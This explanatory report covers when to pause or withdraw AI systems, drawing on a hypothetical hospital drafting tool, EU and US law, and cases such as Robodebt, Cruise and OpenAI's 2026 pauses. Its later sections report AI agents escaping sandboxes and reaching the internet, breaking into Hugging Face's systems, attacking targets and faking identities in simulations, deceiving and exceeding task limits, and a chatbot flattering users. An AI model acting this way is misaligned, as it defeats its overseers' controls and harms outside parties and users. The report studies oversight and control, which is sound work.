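| Authority | The pharmacist on the audit panel, or a named deputy, can pause the drafts without asking anyone |
| A technical stop | A switch in the hospitals' own record software hides the drafts on every ward |
| A fallback | A blank template, and a rota that frees about 320 clinician hours a week |
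| Notice | Prepared messages for wards, family doctors and patients |
| Evidence | For each summary, the patient's record at the time, the draft, the signed version and the model version |
| Conditions for restarting | A known cause, a repair that has passed a test, and approval from the audit panel and the board |

The pharmacist, who does not work on the project, can stop the drafts alone. Several people must approve restarting them, because restarting a faulty system would injure patients, while an unnecessary pause would only waste clinicians' time.

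The group itself has to control the switch that stops the system, because a fault might appear on a night when nobody at the supplier answers. Tartaro recommends regular recall exercises. A drill on one ward would show whether the switch works and whether staff can find the template.

The fallback takes 320 hours a week, the equivalent of eight full-time clinicians. If the group has moved those hours to outpatient clinics, it has to decide before any pause which clinics it would cancel. A three-month pause, the longest the group allows before withdrawal, would take about 4,200 hours.

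Switching off the drafts protects only future patients. If the group catches the bad update after two weeks, about 58 patients already have a signed summary that lacks their new dose, and about three of them can be expected to suffer a serious injury. Some of those injuries may still be preventable, so the message telling family doctors about the pause also has to identify the unreliable letters and ask the doctors to check the doses.

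NIST advises organisations to preserve material for technical, regulatory and legal review. An update to the medication list would overwrite the information the AI system used, so investigators need a copy of the list from the day of the draft to find the cause of the failure.

**Restarting.** In an earlier incident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After a pause, reviewers should therefore check where else the same kind of fault could occur.

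The hospital group also needs a test short enough to be practical. Showing that a version is below the break-even rate takes about 12,000 drafts, or more than a year of work for auditors who read 200 a week. But the fault can appear only in summaries for patients whose dose changed. If those are 4% of summaries, about 480 records provide the same evidence, and the group can take them from past patients as soon as it has a repaired version. This smaller test covers only changes that somebody recorded, so it would miss those made by telephone.

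The group could then restart with a tenth of its summaries, about 190 a week, few enough for the usual auditors to check every draft before a clinician signs it.

### Removing a system for good

Knight had stopped using its old code nine years before the disaster but had left it on its servers. Withdrawal therefore has to include removing or disabling the software. *Statement 40* of Australia's standard for government AI (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) requires agencies to list the components they will shut down or reuse, and to work out what else depends on the system and how the service will continue. Agencies also have to tell staff, partners and users when and why they are withdrawing the system and what the alternatives are.

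Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41*, agencies wipe or repurpose a withdrawn system's computers but keep the records that later audits and inquiries may need. These duties could conflict for AI agents, which carry out tasks with their own memory and tools. *Decommission*, the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents, calls for removing or repurposing each agent's logs. Before doing so, an agency should copy the logs into its permanent records, because they may be the only account of what the agent did.

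### When stopping does harm

Suppose the hospital group pauses the drafts after two years, in a week when many staff are ill. Its clinicians are out of practice and rushed, and they now omit the dose change from 0.3% of handwritten summaries, five times the old rate.

| Who writes the summaries | Serious injuries, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Sound AI system, with clinicians checking | 2 |
| Practised clinicians | 3 |
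| AI system with a mild fault | 4 |
| Rushed clinicians who are out of practice | 15 |
| AI system after the bad update | 75 |

Pausing would still be right after the bad update, but for a mild fault it would nearly quadruple the injuries. With the weak fallback, the group also needs stronger evidence to justify a pause, because pausing reduces expected injuries only if the probability of the severe fault is above about 18%, compared with 1.4% when the clinicians are in practice.

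There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

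The hospital group could keep its clinicians in practice by having them write one summary in 20 by hand. This would use about 830 hours a year, or 5% of the time saved. These summaries would also provide a current baseline, so the group would no longer have to compare the AI system's summaries with ones from years ago.

Practice doesn't help if too few staff remain to do the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. A screening programme that reduced its staff to match would need 79% more reading capacity as soon as it returned to two radiologists per scan, and might have to postpone screening for thousands of women. It could keep agreements with other hospitals to share the reading, or decide in advance which women to screen first.

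Some users have no substitute for a withdrawn system. Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which had given more than 350 blind people a limited form of artificial vision (Strickland and Harris, *IEEE Spectrum*, 2022). When an implant failed, they could not simply switch to another supplier. The implants were not AI, but people who rely on AI to read their post or speak for them could be in a similar position.

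A company can misuse this argument, because its case for never stopping the system gets stronger as more people depend on it. The company should deal with dependence before launch, when it can still arrange a substitute or limit how many people rely on the system. If it has done neither and a severe fault appears, it may have to stop the dangerous function and leave the rest running. For a planned withdrawal, it can give users months of notice and run the old and new services side by side.

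### Duties to stop in European law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" as preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It defines "recall" as getting systems that organisations already have returned, taken out of service or disabled. A supplier that stops selling its drafting system has withdrawn it in this legal sense, even if every existing customer still uses it.

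The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. The hospital group would be a deployer.

| Duty | What sets it off | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a high-risk system | Reason to consider that it breaks the Act | "Immediately" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
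| Deployer suspends a high-risk system | Reason to consider that normal use may present a risk | No fixed period | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Provider reports a serious incident | A likely causal link to the system | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| Operator obeys a national authority's order | A finding that a risky system breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | 2 August 2026 |

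Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that learns of a risk must also investigate the cause at once and inform the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Deployers must also give the system's overseers enough training and authority, and keep automatic logs for at least six months. The overseers don't have to be independent of the team that benefits from the system, so the hospital group would need its own rule requiring independence.

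The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives a limit of 10 days where the system may have caused a death. A provider can meet these reporting duties while the system keeps running.

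artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Procedure at National Level for Dealing with AI Systems Presenting a Risk* sets out what national authorities can do. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator doesn't act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system provisionally in its own country. The measure counts as justified if no other authority or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. A separate article covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act and are dangerous anyway.

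An organisation can't leave it to these authorities to stop a system. The hospital group's bad update would injure four or five patients in 15 working days, and that period begins only after an official evaluation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Union adopted in 2026, gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to deal with such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can eventually order a withdrawal or recall and impose daily penalties on a company that doesn't comply.

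Under the Act (SpringLex, 2024), the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may first hold talks with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk instead of making this request.

### The postponed dates

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties of providers and deployers because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. National Law Review places medical devices in the later group.

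National authorities already have their powers, but the high-risk requirements they would enforce do not apply yet. For now, authorities can act mainly on breaches of the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. The duty to report incidents also has little practical effect until the rules for classifying high-risk systems apply.

If a provider lawfully markets a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption extends to later copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

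A hospital group in the EU would first have to establish whether its drafting system was high-risk, which might depend on whether the system counted as a medical device and needed an outside assessment. The hospital should not wait for that answer, because an omitted dose change injures a patient just as much whatever the software's legal class.

### A duty without a number

None of these European duties specifies how many injuries, or what probability of injury, requires stopping the system. Under EU law, a product "presents a risk" if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. This is a proportionality test, and the deployer has to apply it while the system is running.

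A single figure for all high-risk AI would make little sense, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications could be disastrous in a drug pump. But without a number, an organisation under pressure can keep arguing that the risk is acceptable. The hospital group can make that harder by recording its own limit of 0.06% of signed summaries as its interpretation of the legal duty. If an audit finds 0.1%, the group will struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspend the drafts.

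American law also relies mostly on qualitative standards, apart from the definitions of catastrophe in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the previous administration's rules for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet them unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, but the memorandum does not specify an error rate at which a system fails.

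Companies carry out most medical device recalls themselves, but the Food and Drug Administration can order one if there is a "reasonable probability" that a device will cause serious harm or death. Its definition of a recall includes repairs made where the device is in use, so a software update can count as a recall even if no hospital has to stop using the product. A hospital that receives a recall notice therefore needs to check whether to install an update or switch the system off. The AI Act defines a recall differently.

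In a vehicle recall, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and offer a free remedy, which may be a software update sent to the car. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect can exist when a significant number of parts fail in normal use. The court defined "significant" only as more than negligible and said the number required depends on the facts, including how dangerous the failure is.

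The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each country that joins to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention doesn't require a country to impose either, so a government could meet this duty by considering a moratorium and rejecting it.

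## What happened when real systems reached the point of stopping

The law mostly leaves organisations to judge when a system has become too dangerous to run. The Australian government took nearly five years to stop a faulty debt scheme, while OpenAI began rolling back a faulty chatbot update within three days. These and the other cases below also differ in whether anyone had written a threshold beforehand, what triggered the stop, who decided and what followed.

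### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, used ordinary automation, not machine learning. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government could claim a debt, and the person had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

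The calculation gives wrong results for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The software would find an overpayment even though the person had reported everything correctly.

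Government lawyers warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet still said no change in the law was needed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other people with debts could not easily use them.

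Ministers stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, about two months after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. Eight days later the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When that court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that amount.

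The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Nobody had written down the conditions for stopping the scheme, and the expected savings were already in the budget. A rule to pause if a tribunal found the method unlawful would have stopped it 32 months earlier. The government had disregarded its own lawyers and might have disregarded that rule too, but it would have been harder to do so quietly.

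### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but here it added to her injuries.

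California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the pedestrian's injury. Its rules allow an immediate suspension if there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, but they set no numerical threshold for that risk. More than nine weeks before the suspension, in August, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine.

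Part of the delay came from a dispute over evidence. The department said that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown them everything. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. If a regulator's trigger for stopping a system depends on the operator's evidence, the operator should be strictly required to hand it over, as with the 24-hour reporting rule in Utah's acne pilot.

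Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California had only suspended the permits, but Cruise never again carried passengers there without a driver.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the account OpenAI published that May, the update had scored well on its standard tests and the users who tried it first seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results, so it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

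One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI found that the new signal had weakened another that limited flattery. User approval was therefore both a likely cause of the problem and an unreliable measure of the update's benefit, because the early users who liked the update may have liked being flattered.

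The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It could act quickly because users had noticed the fault at once and the previous version still worked.

OpenAI then decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. That decision seems right. A tester's unease proves little, but in April 2025 it would have justified spending a few days building a test for flattery.

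### OpenAI's cyber threshold

The clearest case of a company acting on its own published limit came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capabilities, and also while developing one with "Critical" capabilities. In cybersecurity, Critical capabilities include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

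OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

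OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, much as the hypothetical hospital group pauses at a 5% probability of a severe fault.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded feedback) on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer.

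OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier warning from an internal model designed to work for long periods. The model was told to post some results only on the messaging service Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and published them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access, turned such failures into tests, and replayed some of the old tasks with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases OpenAI judged low-severity, so it restored limited access.

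That was a sensible way to restart, but the repair was too narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that before the Hugging Face incident its monitoring did not cover every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. Knight Capital made the same kind of mistake in 2011, when it fixed one trading desk without checking its other systems.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement about Astra, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company reported the following results from its own tests, in which the earlier model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

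| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but at 91.5%, the model still fails to refuse about one request in 12, and OpenAI relies on other filters and monitoring to stop those requests. The framework is a written rule for slowing down, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and sets no minimum refusal rate. OpenAI therefore used its own judgment of what was enough when it decided to go ahead.

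Outside testing was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra, by then on sale as GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) lists examples such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

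The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tests differed. Astra scored 0% on the test that OpenAI had based on the Hugging Face incident. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warns that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause. A company that relies only on its own tests could fail to notice that the cause remains.

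### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was doing a training task that involved searching an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

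A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for its most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. If this alert fell under that rule, stopping took about five times as long as it should have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed.

OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It seems to have stopped the affected run within hours and the rest about five days later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, places the decision on the wider pause hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. The company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top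 AI models* (2026), also describes the wider pause as a later decision. 日本時事新聞, however, dates the wider pause from 20 September to 1 October.

The wider pause happened because part of OpenAI's safety case had turned out to be wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. This one relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. A broken assumption is a good trigger for a pause because people can observe it before anyone is harmed.

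OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks. It now trains its leading models offline, and a central control can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would have shortened only the last part of the September delay, because staff still have to decide to give the order. The 30-minute rule matters more for that decision than the speed of the control.

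Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed the limits of its task.

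According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders cannot tell what the bar was, how far the model fell short or when it first failed a test. Andrea Baronchelli, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre, supports the decision to hold the model back but notes that the published information does not show how likely it was to cause harm.

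This looks like progress compared with the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour that worried it, and it acted on them the day before its annual developer conference, when cancelling a launch was especially awkward. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the decision covers only one version, and OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the failings.

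Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a competitor under the same commercial pressure might decide differently. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, had made a similar objection about Google. Google had reported that a model passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks, but Google alone chose that level, judged whether the model had reached it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety.

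A company can stop a training run in hours, whereas a regulator might need weeks. That is a good reason to let the company stop on its own authority, but a much weaker reason to let it decide alone when to resume or release. At the hospital group, for example, the pharmacist can pause the drafts alone, but several people must approve restarting them.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend).

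Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible if research at Anthropic and training at other companies both continue.

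This is an estimate from a model, and it covers only when the danger arrives. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or less likely to misbehave. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic wanted to fix by January. An end date is a poor substitute for stating what must be done before the delay ends. If the work is unfinished in January, the company will have to choose between keeping to the schedule and finishing the work.

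### Promises on paper

Most leading developers have written about stopping. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 published safety policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

A condition for pausing can be too vague to bind the company that wrote it. In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', so if one company lowered its standards,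 others could follow without breaking their policies.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding and draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable. The study also scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. OpenAI's stops in 2026 show that a company can do more than its policy clearly requires, and the September delay suggests that a company can also do less than it requires.

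Some policies have become weaker. SaferAI found revisions that made commitments less specific or less strict without a clear justification. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It released the model, Claude Opus 4, about a week later.

Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. According to *Time*, the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

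Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that model testing was often too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as calling safety "a collective action problem", meaning that the overall risk depends on what several developers do.

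Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft of the policy. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Leveson describes the same drift in organisations before accidents. Anterola and colleagues object to another change, the removal of cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had said that cyberattacks could pose serious risks but left the threshold to be decided later. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting a threshold, six months before OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its own cyber threshold.

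### Bending or learning

One reading of this record is that companies keep the thresholds they set in advance only until doing so would mean giving up something important. Anthropic loosened its promise to stop as competition grew, and OpenAI released its first Critical model less than two months after it first suspected the model had reached that level.

The other reading is that companies wrote their first thresholds with little knowledge and were right to change them rather than keep them for the sake of consistency. OpenAI published its framework in 2023, when no model was close to the cyber threshold. The incidents of 2026 showed that models could do damage during training and internal testing, and OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and wider monitoring.

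The reason for a revision and its direction help distinguish the two. OpenAI's changes to its training rules followed new evidence of danger and made the rules stricter, so they look like learning. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral promise fits the first reading better, because the main reason was what competitors were doing. Competitors' actions can make keeping the promise a disadvantage, but they don't make a model any less dangerous.

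Anthropic's argument still has some merit. If stopping alone would delay the danger by only a few days, the benefit may not justify what the company would lose, which is itself a proportionality judgment. The AI Futures Project's estimate gives this view some support. But a company can include such a condition in its promise from the start, for instance by committing to stop if its main competitors do too. A limit is harder to trust when the company adds the exception only as it nears the limit.

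The decision to delay training in November, after Anthropic had dropped the firm promise, also shows that a company can stop without a rule that forces it to. But without such a rule, it cannot assure anyone that it will stop next time. When the hospital group's board reviews its own thresholds, anyone who proposes raising one should have to show that the harm is smaller than the board had thought.

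Like the accident investigations cited earlier, these cases are not a representative sample. Companies also choose much of what they reveal about their own models. A developer that quietly abandons a dangerous model or ignores a failed test leaves no public record. Jackson reports that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The table compares the stops that became public.

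| Case | Threshold written beforehand | What set off the stop | From first warning to action | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | The Solicitor-General's advice and a court case | Nearly five years | Ministers | Refunds, a settlement and a Royal Commission |
| Cruise | Yes, but without a number | The dragging of a pedestrian and a dispute over the video | Over nine weeks after the request to halve the fleet; 22 days after the crash | California's regulator | A national halt, then the end of the business |
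| GPT-4o update | No | Flattery that users noticed | Three days after full launch; testers had doubts before it | OpenAI | A return to the earlier version; behaviour can now block a launch |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes, a capability threshold | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | About a day after OpenAI reached that conclusion | OpenAI | A partial pause, then release with more safeguards |
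| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, a 30-minute rule for serious alerts | An agent reached the internet | Two and a half hours for the run; apparently about five days for the wider pause | OpenAI | Offline training and a faster way to stop |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal standard, not public | Poor results on alignment tests | Not public | OpenAI | No release; later versions will use the same base model |
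| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None that set it off | The company's own judgment, without an incident | Not applicable | Anthropic | Pretraining postponed to January |
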